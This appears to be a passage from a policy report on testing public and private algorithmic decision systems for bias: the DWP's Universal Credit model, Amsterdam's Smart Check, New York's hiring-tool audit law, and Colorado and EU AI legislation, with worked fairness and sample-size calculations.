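The National Audit Office agreed that the model was referring too many people aged 45 and over and too many foreign nationals. It also noted that the department had tested only age, one of the nine protected characteristics. But it praised the department for becoming more open and encouraged it to expand its use of machine learning. Four more models were then in development. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* also reports disparities in pilot tools, and the campaign group wants the department to stop using any tool with unexplained bias.

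In December 2025 the department published a transparency record, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, which commits it to retraining the model if a fairness assessment finds disparities. The department withheld the model's design and most details of its data. In April 2026, nine months after the department promised to retrain the model, Trendall reported that an effectiveness assessment due later that year would give details of the changes. In July the department sent MPs an assessment, listed as the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). The National Audit Office's annual report on the department that month, *Report on Accounts* (2026), covers total fraud and error but does not discuss the model.

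In August the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens living in Britain after Brexit, closed its own inquiry. *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (IMA, 2026) explains that officials had shown the IMA classified information, and that the IMA was satisfied that nationality was not a risk factor in the model. But a model that does not use nationality can still treat foreign nationals differently if it uses something associated with nationality, such as a short address history. The department's figures showed a large difference in referrals, although they did not separate European citizens from other foreign nationals.

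### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam did more than the department to build a fair model and to let outsiders examine it. The Dutch newspaper Trouw reports that biased algorithms had already harmed innocent people in the Dutch welfare system, and that the city wanted to avoid repeating this. The city's model, Smart Check, was meant to identify welfare applications that deserved investigation. The city hoped the model would help it investigate fewer people, reject a higher share of those it investigated, and avoid bias, and that it would perform better than caseworkers.

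Smart Check used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, none of which directly stated sex or ethnic background. The city chose a type of model whose workings people can read. The model flagged applications scoring above 0.56 for an investigator, who could demand bank statements, call the applicant to a meeting or visit their home. A false alarm could be much more intrusive than a day's delay to a loan.

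Journalists analysed the project in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city could not legally give them applicants' records, so it ran their tests itself and sent back totals. They had to trust those totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. But they received enough information to calculate several measures of bias, which cannot be done with the ratios the British department published. The table gives their results for the first version of the model.

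| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of flagged applicants wrongly flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share of applicants not needing investigation who were flagged (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on three of these measures and Dutch applicants on the fourth, the share of flags that were wrong.

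Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, reasoning that this would spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure made the disparity look smaller than the false positive rate did. Non-Dutch applicants fared about 30 per cent worse on the city's measure, but their false positive rate was 70 per cent higher. The city's measure divides the mistakes by everyone in the group, including people who did need investigating, and such people were more common among non-Dutch applicants. An honest applicant would probably care more about the false positive rate, which is the chance of being flagged among people who did not need investigating.

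### Reweighting and the live pilot

The city tried the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as people with Western ones. Caseworkers had different biases, wrongly investigating women more often than men and Dutch applicants somewhat more often than non-Dutch ones.

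Smart Check had been trained on past investigations, so the city reweighted the training data, changing how much each past case counted. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. It did the reverse among cases that had not deserved investigation. This weakened the link in the data between a non-Western background and a suspicious application. When the city repeated its test, the two groups had almost the same share of false alarms.

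Other measures got worse. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. The city had corrected only for nationality. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and that gap widened too.

From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on all new applications. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. In late November the city announced that it would abandon the model. The model's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, lists it as out of use since September 2023.

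Lighthouse Reports could explain only part of this. More than half the past cases in the training data had deserved investigation, but the city's caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people. A model trained on such data will probably flag too many applications, which the city could have corrected by raising the threshold. Nobody established why the bias changed direction. The new pattern resembled the caseworkers' old one, perhaps by coincidence. Although people could read the model's workings, the city did not foresee how it would behave with new applicants.

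Without the live pilot, Amsterdam might have relied for years on a test that showed almost no bias by nationality. People disagree about whether the city should have continued. Guo and Geiger (2025), in *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, ask whether such programs can ever be fair. In the version republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, Paul de Koning, a consultant to the city, regards Smart Check as progress towards a fairer system, while the digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart sees a risk to people's rights that no technical adjustment could remove.

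### Why measures of fairness conflict

The measures in Amsterdam disagreed partly because the two groups differed in how many applications deserved investigation. The figures in the table imply that about 47 per cent of the Dutch applications did, and about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch ones. When such rates differ, a model generally cannot be fair by every measure at once. The reason is an identity that holds for any group and any model that makes at least one correct flag:

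FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × TPR

- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of honest people whom the model flags.
- p is the share of the group who have committed fraud.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have committed fraud.
- TPR is the true positive rate, the share of fraudsters whom the model flags.

Suppose a model assesses two groups of 1,000 people each. The groups differ only in their fraud rates, which are 10 per cent in the first and 20 per cent in the second. In both groups the model catches 60 per cent of the fraudsters (a TPR of 0.6), and half of its flags are correct (a PPV of 0.5).

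The first group contains 100 fraudsters, of whom the model flags 60. Since half of all flags are correct, it also flags 60 of the group's 900 honest people, a false positive rate of about 6.7 per cent. The second group contains 200 fraudsters, of whom the model flags 120, along with 120 of the 800 honest people. The false positive rate in this group is 15 per cent.

The operator can truthfully say that the model is unbiased, because in both groups half the flags are correct and the model catches the same share of fraudsters. But honest people in the second group can rightly object that the model flags them at more than twice the rate it flags honest people in the first. The operator could lower the second group's false positive rate to 6.7 per cent while keeping half the flags correct, but the model would then catch only about 27 per cent of that group's fraudsters.

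The conflict disappears if both groups have the same fraud rate, because the three quantities on the right-hand side can then be the same for both. It also disappears if the model never flags an honest person, because the false positive rate is then zero for both groups. Real fraud models make mistakes, so in practice the conflict depends mainly on whether the groups' fraud rates differ.

When the underlying rates differ between groups, the identity shows that a model that makes errors cannot equalise every measure, but a more accurate model may narrow several gaps at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in claiming that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. An operator that has found a disparity cannot use the mathematics as an excuse for not improving the model.

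Nobody observes the fraud rate directly, and both organisations treated the judgement of their own staff as the truth. If officials are more suspicious of documents from foreign nationals, they will refuse more of those claimants' requests, and the department will count the refusals as correct referrals. Hiding the score from officials does not solve this, because they still see the claimant's details. The finding that referrals of foreign and UK nationals were equally likely to be correct is therefore only as reliable as the officials' decisions.

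A legal duty to test for bias would leave an organisation free to choose the measure that makes its model look best. Publishing the number of correct and incorrect decisions for each group would let others calculate the other measures.

### Testing by race without data on race

Whatever measure it chooses, an organisation cannot compare how it treats different groups if it does not know who belongs to them. The monitoring that the 2001 Order called for depended on records of ethnicity. Questions about ethnicity and other characteristics are optional for Universal Credit claimants. DWP analyses a characteristic only if at least 70 per cent of the relevant claimants have given an answer other than "prefer not to say". Too few of the people whom the model flagged had stated their ethnicity, so the department did not test for racial bias.

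The department had a good reason to be careful. Suppose the model flags 400 of 10,000 Black claimants, or 4 per cent. If 80 per cent of those it does not flag have stated their ethnicity, but only 40 per cent of those it flags have, the department's data will include 7,840 Black claimants, of whom 160 were flagged. That is about 2 per cent, half the true rate. But the rule also means that the department can keep using a model indefinitely without knowing how it treats people of different races. Amnesty International, quoted by Trendall, told MPs that the department may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

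British law allows an organisation in this position to collect the data. Data protection law restricts the use of information about ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, but the Data Protection Act 2018 makes an exception for monitoring equality of opportunity or treatment. The organisation must not use the information to make decisions about individuals or in a way likely to cause them substantial damage or distress, and must stop using a person's information if they object in writing.

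The simplest method is to ask more people. The department could explain why it wants the answers and keep those answers out of the file that officials see. It could also survey a random sample of flagged and unflagged claimants after their cases close, and follow up with those who do not reply. A few thousand responses collected carefully in this way might be more useful than a million incomplete forms.

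The department could also ask another public body to link the claims to existing records of ethnicity, such as census answers, and return only totals for each group. The bodies would need a legal power to share the data. Currie and Spring found that the department had already agreed to match its records with those of the tax authority, the Land Registry, the Home Office and the Student Loans Company to look for fraud and error.

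Where ethnicity isn't recorded, analysts can estimate it from surnames and the make-up of neighbourhoods. This can give a useful first indication for a large group, but it makes many mistakes about individuals. In Britain it works poorly for Black Caribbean people, many of whom share surnames with white people. Such errors tend to blur differences between groups, so finding no bias would be weak evidence that none exists. Estimated ethnicity is also sensitive information, and the people concerned have had no chance to correct it.

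The privacy objection is serious. Claimants who fear unfair suspicion because of their race have reason not to disclose it to a fraud department. Officials might misuse the information, someone might steal it, or a later government might change the rules on its use. The claimants who most distrust the department may refuse to answer, and their cases may be the ones that most need checking. South Wales Police faced a similar conflict when it deleted the facial data of passers-by.

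The privacy objection is much stronger against recording everyone's ethnicity on their benefit file than against a voluntary survey held by a separate body. Amsterdam's arrangement with the journalists also shows that outsiders can test a model without receiving anyone's records. Privacy is a good reason to limit how much data the department collects and who can see it, but given these alternatives, it is a weak reason not to test at all. A claimant could rely on *Bridges* to argue that the department should have tried one of these methods by now.

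## New York City's bias audit law for hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 requires private employers that use certain kinds of hiring software to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, using a formula the city prescribes, and to publish the results. The City Council passed the law in 2021, and the city has enforced it since 5 July 2023. British law, by contrast, left the Department for Work and Pensions to choose how it tested its fraud model for bias, and does not require a supermarket to test a program that ranks job applicants at all. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), New York was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. The law is the closest working example of a duty on private organisations that use algorithms to produce audit evidence even if no one has complained.

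### What employers must do

The law applies when an employer or employment agency uses an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for a job or promotion in the city. DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144* adds that it also covers remote jobs associated with a New York office. The employer must:

- obtain a bias audit of the tool, no more than a year old, from an independent auditor;
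- post a summary of the latest audit on the employment section of its website;
- tell candidates at least ten business days in advance that it will use the tool, and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

The notice must include instructions for requesting a different selection process, but the employer need not provide one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces these rules, with penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues point out that the law does not specify whether violations are counted per tool, per job advertisement or per applicant. If they are counted per tool, an employer could owe at most $547,500 a year for one tool. The law does not give rejected applicants a right to sue over a missing audit.

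All these duties fall on the deployer, not the provider. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, explain that most providers are probably outside the city's jurisdiction and American employment law generally concerns the employer's decisions. But the provider often holds the data the auditor needs. Between July 2023 and January 2024, Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts who worked with the law. One auditor said that getting providers to cooperate was "one of the biggest obstacles" for clients, and others said that non-disclosure agreements had kept data from them. South Wales Police faced a similar problem when NEC would not disclose its training data.

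### How employers can decide that they are exempt

The law covers only software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. When Groves and colleagues did their research, they knew of no product that fully replaced human recruiters, so the scope of the law depended on the meaning of "substantially assist". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the city's definition. An employer is using a tool in this way if it:

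- relies solely on the tool's output, such as a score or ranking;
- gives that output more weight than any other criterion; or
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion that people reached on other grounds.

Suppose the supermarket from the earlier examples opens shops in New York. Its managers interview only the program's top fifty, so the ranking decides who gets an interview, and the company needs an audit. If the company tells managers to give equal weight to the ranking and to their own reading of each application, the same program falls outside the law. Managers with 900 applications to read might still follow the ranking, and applicants have no formal way to challenge the company's account of how it uses the program.

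This wording was controversial before the law took effect. Groves and colleagues analysed 46 public comments on the city's final draft of the rules. Civil society groups often asked the city to remove the "substantially assist" test because it would let employers declare themselves exempt, while industry wanted to keep it. The city kept the test, so employers can declare themselves exempt, much as the Department of Health screened out its own policies. They do not have to publish that decision or their reasons for it.

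### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The main figure in every audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If the supermarket's program selects 60 of 200 white applicants and 33 of 150 Black applicants for interview, the selection rates are 30 per cent and 22 per cent, and the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.22 ÷ 0.30, or 0.73. A ratio of 1 would mean that the program selected both groups at the same rate.

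Auditors must calculate the ratio for each sex, for each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations such as Black women. Requiring the combinations is a strength of the law, because the British police database tool made far more errors about Black women than would be expected from its separate results for race and sex. The audit does not have to cover age or disability.

Federal agencies in the United States have long used a guideline called the four-fifths rule. They generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination, if it is less than four-fifths (0.8) of the highest group's rate. The supermarket's ratio of 0.73 is below this threshold. But the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal discrimination law at work, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". An employer whose ratio is below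 0.8 may be able to justify its method, and a ratio above 0.8 doesn't rule out discrimination.

The city law does not adopt the four-fifths rule or set any other pass mark. Under the city law, the supermarket would have to publish its ratio of 0.73 but could then keep using the program without changing it or explaining the result. Other laws against discrimination would still apply.

Many tools give applicants a score and leave the employer to decide how high a score is good enough. For these tools, the auditor calculates what share of each group scored above the median for all applicants. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, object that the employer's cut-off may be far from the median. Suppose 200 white and 200 Black people apply to one shop, and 100 from each group score above the median. The published impact ratio is 1. But if the shop interviews the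 fifty top scorers, and 40 of them are white and 10 are Black, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25.

### How many applicants an audit needs

The ratio of 0.73 in the first example came from only 350 applicants. If the program favoured neither group, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 9 per cent of the time. That is above the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, so the supermarket's result would fail the four-fifths rule, but it would not be strong evidence that the program favours white applicants.

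An auditor who wants a more reliable answer needs many more people. Suppose a tool's true selection rates are 10 per cent for one group and 8 per cent for another, which gives an impact ratio of exactly 0.8. The auditor wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference (80 per cent power), using a test that would raise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time if there were no difference. A standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is:

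n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent significance level, and 0.84 to 80 per cent power. With rates of 0.10 and 0.08, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1636 ÷ 0.0004, or about 3,200 people in each group.

The impact ratio is 0.8 in every row of the next table, but the number of people needed rises steeply as selection becomes rarer.

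| Higher selection rate | Lower selection rate | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | about 380 |
| 10% | 8% | about 3,200 |
| 2% | 1.6% | about 17,300 |

A company that hires a few dozen people a year will rarely have enough applicants to calculate a reliable impact ratio. By chance, its published ratio might be 0.7 for a fair tool or 0.95 for a biased one. The law does not require the company to publish a margin of error.

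### Pooled data and test data

An employer can get a larger sample by relying on an audit that combines records from many employers using the same tool, but only if it has contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Combining records can hide what happens at a particular company. Suppose 20 employers each use a program on 100 white and 100 Black applicants. At 19 of them, it selects 30 people from each group. At the twentieth, it selects 30 white applicants but only 15 Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.5. Across all 20, the program selects 600 of 2,000 white applicants and 585 of 2,000 Black applicants. The combined ratio is 0.975, and the twentieth employer can post that figure on its website.

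Gerchick and colleagues studied all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They often could not tell how much of an employer's own data its audit contained. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies had posted reports about tools from the same provider, and these reports appeared to include results from the same analyses.

If there isn't enough real data, the auditor can use test data, such as invented applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found that 16 per cent of audit reports did this. In some cases the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function instead of the tool, so the scores could not show whether the tool was biased.

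The auditor also has considerable freedom in choosing real data. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that an audit may exclude some historical data, such as particular periods, if it discloses the exclusion. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that a dishonest firm could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

### Unknown race and small groups

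Applicants often do not state their race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83 per cent of the audits they examined lacked this information for some applicants. In several audits, applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest. The auditor leaves these applicants out of the impact ratios but must publish how many there are.

Suppose that 100 more people applied to the supermarket without stating their race. If all of them were Black and the program rejected them all, it would have selected 33 of 250 Black applicants, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.73 to 0.44. If the program selected all 100 instead, the ratio would rise to 1.77.

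Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits. In the worst case, 70 per cent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants with missing information are unlikely to all belong to the same group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

The researchers recommend that auditors also publish the selection rate for applicants of unknown race, which the law does not require. If the program had selected 25 of the 100 unknown applicants and the rate for white applicants stayed the same, the ratio for Black applicants would be between about 0.5 and 1.1. That range is still wide, but much narrower than before.

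The rules forbid employers to guess applicants' race or sex, but auditors told Groves and colleagues that some employers still inferred them from names. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were men because about half the national population is male. An audit that uses invented figures like these cannot reveal a difference between men and women.

An auditor may also omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. This rule has a good statistical reason, since in a group of ten people a single decision changes the selection rate by ten percentage points. But it tends to leave out the same groups in audit after audit. Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted 20 per cent of impact ratios under this rule, mostly those of Indigenous groups. Pooling data would solve the problem only on a huge scale, because a pool would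 need 160,000 applicants to include 3,200 from a group that makes up 2 per cent of them.

### What researchers found

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits, as a determined job seeker might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked the students' results and wrote to the employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit. Most of the employers in the sample recruited graduates of Cornell University, so the results may not apply to shops and warehouses.

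The study does not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit might not use hiring software, might have decided that the law did not cover its software, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their letters, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One company said it used hiring software elsewhere but had stopped using it for New York jobs. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reported that some employers were avoiding such software.

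Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected from these early audits were below 0.8. However, people who worked on the audits had told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell short of the four-fifths rule. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. Before the students began their search, one employer took down an audit with two ratios below 0.8, though nobody outside the company knows why.

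Employers have a financial reason to hide a bad result. Someone who sues for discrimination can use a published impact ratio of 0.6 as evidence, and losing a major lawsuit could cost more than the city's penalties. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to adverse impact cases, which reduced the risk from federal regulators, but private claimants can still bring them.

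The larger study by Gerchick and colleagues found less favourable results, with at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of audits. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier study, because each audit contains many ratios and a single low one is enough for it to be included in that percentage. Some of the low ratios probably reflect chance in small groups. None of them came from comparisons by sex alone. In 41 per cent of the sets of results with a low ratio, the tool had selected a non-white group at less than four-fifths of the white rate. The rest showed no clear pattern.

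The audits were not all comparable, even though the formula was simple. The law requires auditors to divide by the highest selection rate, so an impact ratio calculated correctly cannot be above 1. But 54 per cent of the audits contained a ratio above 1, so their auditors had used some other group for comparison. The city keeps no central collection of audits, and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. The researchers found 25 audit reports for 2023, but a 2024 successor for only 13 of them.

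### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective".

The city relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law and had received very few. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's public helpline, 75 per cent of their calls never reached the department responsible. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. A better helpline would not solve the whole problem, because an applicant who has received no notice may not know that the employer used a tool.

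The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how the companies published the results. Researchers had already identified all 32 companies as having published audits, so neither review could have found employers that had published nothing.

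Wright and colleagues had written that the law did not give the department power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller concluded that the department could look for violations without waiting for complaints but rarely did. The department had also made little use of the city's technology office, which had agreed to help it assess tools.

The department replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. According to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, the department agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, checks that employers renew their audits each year, and more help from the technology office. But it would not study why so few people complained, set up a process for finding violations on its own initiative, or commit to fully investigating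 the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

### Changes in 2026

The department's capacity to enforce the law has grown since then. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given it more money and staff, and that it has a new research and analytics division. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously headed consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, where he had a reputation for aggressive enforcement. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. However, the department also has to deal with hidden fees, personalised prices and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, so it will have to divide its attention between these and the audit law.

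In August, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still described tighter enforcement of the audit law as possible if the department carried out the Comptroller's recommendations. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. Neither the study nor the department's larger budget changes the definition that lets employers decide they are exempt.

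### Whether the law is a good model

Despite these failures, the law has advantages over the British duties. An employer has to use the city's formula, so it cannot choose whichever measure of fairness makes its software look best. Outsiders can also check the results. Gerchick and colleagues combined audits from 31 organisations and calculated how missing data might have changed the results. They could not have done this with Race Equality Schemes, because the 2001 Order did not prescribe a common measure of how policies affected different groups.

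Some auditors thought the law had changed their clients' behaviour. One described clients who first insisted they must have supplied the wrong data, then despaired, and finally accepted the result. Another compared the law to the first pancake, which usually turns out badly but has to be made before the better ones. These auditors earn money from the law, so they have a reason to see benefits in it, but their accounts are plausible. A company that has never calculated its selection rates will learn something from doing so.

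The impact ratio does not show whether a tool rejects good candidates or chooses people who will do the job well. A program that picked applicants at random would tend to score close to 1. Legislators could broaden the audits by adding age, disability and the cut-offs that employers actually use, while keeping a standard formula.

A more serious problem is that the law doesn't require employers to fix a tool that gets a bad result. An employer can comply by publishing an impact ratio of 0.5 and doing nothing about it, but breaks the law if it has a ratio of 0.95 and doesn't publish it. Publishing a poor result also exposes an employer to lawsuits, while keeping quiet carries little risk of a penalty. Requiring a ratio of at least 0.8 would force employers to act on more of the bad results, but in small samples some fair tools would fail by chance.

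The law's most damaging flaw is that employers can easily exempt themselves, which makes the published audits unrepresentative. Nobody knows how many employers should have published an audit, so researchers cannot tell whether hiring tools in the city are becoming fairer. Wright and colleagues propose that the law cover any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. The supermarket would then need an audit whatever instructions it gave its managers.

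It is also unclear whether applicants benefit when an employer stops using hiring software because of the law. The human recruiters who replace it may be more or less biased, and employers do not have to publish impact ratios for their decisions.

Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York's but leaves out the audits. According to the Washington Legal Foundation, employers will have to tell applicants about a tool, its purpose and the data it analyses. They will not have to test it for bias, although a court hearing a discrimination claim may take into account any testing they have done. This gives employers some reason to test their software, but the law will not require them to show anyone the results.

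## Colorado and the European Union: duties on private deployers

New York's audit law covers only hiring and promotion. In 2024 Colorado and the European Union each passed a broader law, covering private organisations that use automated systems in employment, lending, education and insurance. Neither has yet put the main duties into practice. Colorado replaced its law in May 2026 before enforcing it, and the EU has postponed its duties on high-risk systems until December 2027.

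Suppose a lender buys a credit-scoring model from a software company and approves every applicant who scores above a cut-off. If the lender tested the model on past applicants, it would find that 60 per cent of white applicants and 42 per cent of Hispanic applicants score above the cut-off, an impact ratio of 0.7. This gap would not prove unlawful discrimination, because the groups might differ in income or existing debts, but somebody ought to know about it and be able to explain it.

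### Colorado's 2024 Act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), known as the Colorado AI Act, required providers (called "developers" in the Act) and deployers of high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A system was high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a decision about someone's access to a job, loan, home or other important service. According to Faegre Drinker's *Colorado Legislature Passes New AI Regulation* (2024), algorithmic discrimination included unlawful "impact" as well as unlawful treatment, so the duty covered what British law calls indirect discrimination.

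Reasonable care is a more demanding standard than due regard. A lender that studied the gap in its approval rates, considered it seriously and then did nothing might have shown due regard, but would have found it harder to show reasonable care to protect Hispanic applicants.

The Act also told deployers what to do. HR Dive and a summary by the New Mexico Legislature describe most of the steps. A deployer had to:

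- run a risk management programme for its high-risk systems;
- complete an impact assessment every year, and within 90 days of a substantial modification;
- tell people that it was using the system, and publish a statement about the systems it used;
- notify the state attorney general within 90 days if it discovered that a system had caused discrimination.

The lender would have reported any bias testing in its impact assessment. There it had to analyse any known or reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination, describe what it had done about that risk, and list the measures it used to evaluate the model. The Act did not prescribe a test or require approval rates by race. But the provider had to give the lender documents explaining how it had evaluated the model for discrimination before selling it, and the lender could have used these as a starting point. The attorney general could demand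 to see the assessment, but rejected applicants could not.

### The presumption of reasonable care

A deployer that followed the steps gained a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care. If the attorney general sued, the court would assume that the lender had been careful, and the attorney general would have to produce evidence that it had not.

This gave companies a reason to create evidence, whereas New York's law largely fails to give them one. An impact assessment would have helped to protect a Colorado lender, but only in cases brought by the attorney general. An applicant could still sue under ordinary discrimination law, much as a British claimant could sue a public body that had complied with its positive duty.

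A lender could earn the presumption with poor paperwork. One that had never compared approval rates between groups might truthfully write that it knew of no discrimination. The attorney general could argue that the risk was foreseeable, but only after requesting the assessment and reading it critically. Nobody else could bring a case under the Act.

### Postponement, lawsuit and replacement

Governor Jared Polis signed the Act in May 2024 but was already calling for revisions, according to the National Law Review. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* explains that the state later moved the Act's effective date from February 2026 to 30 June. In April 2026 the AI company xAI challenged the Act in federal court. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April.

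On 14 May Polis signed a replacement for the Colorado AI Act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing concern about overregulation, reflected in the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the EU's delay.

The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027. Read literally, that date left the 2024 Act on the statute book for the second half of 2026, but the attorney general had said he would not enforce it over the summer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's lawsuit might delay the new law too. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January as the starting date and described the old Act as "never implemented".

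| Duty | 2024 Act | From January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Providers and deployers | Dropped, with the presumption |
| Risk management programme | Deployers | Dropped |
| Impact assessment | Deployers, every year and after substantial changes | Dropped |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovery | Dropped |
| Provider's documents for deployers | Had to explain how the provider evaluated the system for discrimination | Kept, but need only cover uses, types of training data, known risks and instructions |
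| Notice to the people affected | Before and after a decision | Kept, with an explanation within 30 days of an adverse outcome |
| Correction of data and human review | After an adverse decision | Kept, with review only as far as commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Kept, usually with 60 days to fix a violation first |

### The lender in Colorado from 2027

The new law does not require any document to show that anyone tested the lender's model for bias. The lender must keep records for three years to show that it complied, but these mainly cover its duties on notices, corrections and reviews. If the lender runs a test and finds the gap in approval rates, the new law does not require it to tell the attorney general or change the model.

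The provider must tell the lender about the model's "known limitations", including known risks. It would probably have to disclose a gap it found by testing the model, so a provider that never tests avoids that disclosure. The Department of Health's screening form rewarded missing data in the same way.

The law covers more systems than New York's. It applies if a system's output is more than a minimal factor in a decision and affects the outcome. The supermarket could avoid New York's law by telling managers to give the ranking and their own judgement equal weight, but that would not exempt it from this one. However, the supermarket would only have to give applicants notices and a chance to challenge the result, and would not need a bias audit.

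The new rules on liability may do more to encourage testing. If a rejected applicant sues for discrimination under state law, the court must divide fault between the provider and the deployer according to each one's responsibility. The provider is responsible only if the deployer used the system as the provider intended. Neither company can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other, so a lender has a reason to test a system before buying it. Holland & Knight (2026) advise companies to review their contracts with AI suppliers immediately. Applicants, however, will learn only that the model played a part in their refusal and, if they ask, what kinds of data it used. They will not learn how it treated other applicants, which they would need to know to suspect indirect discrimination.

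Enforcement will be small at first. For the 2026–27 financial year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

Insurers are a partial exception to the retreat from testing. A separate Colorado law of 2021 prohibits insurers from using algorithms that discriminate unfairly and requires insurers to check for such discrimination. Insurers subject to that law count as complying with the new law in their insurance business.

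### The provider's evidence in the EU

The EU AI Act, adopted in June 2024, also classifies some systems as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. It makes the provider responsible for most of the testing. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the full text with the 2026 amendments marked.

Article 10 requires the provider to check its training and testing data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. Article 11 requires the provider to write a technical file before it sells the system. The file must include signed and dated test reports and the measures the provider used to check for potentially discriminatory effects. The Act requires audit evidence more clearly than Colorado ever did, but it does not prescribe a formula or set a pass mark.

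The provider must keep the file for ten years and show it to regulators on request. The lender has no right to the whole file but receives instructions for use, which must state, "when appropriate", how well the system performs for particular groups. That could give the lender the information South Wales Police lacked, but the words "when appropriate" leave the provider some room to omit it.

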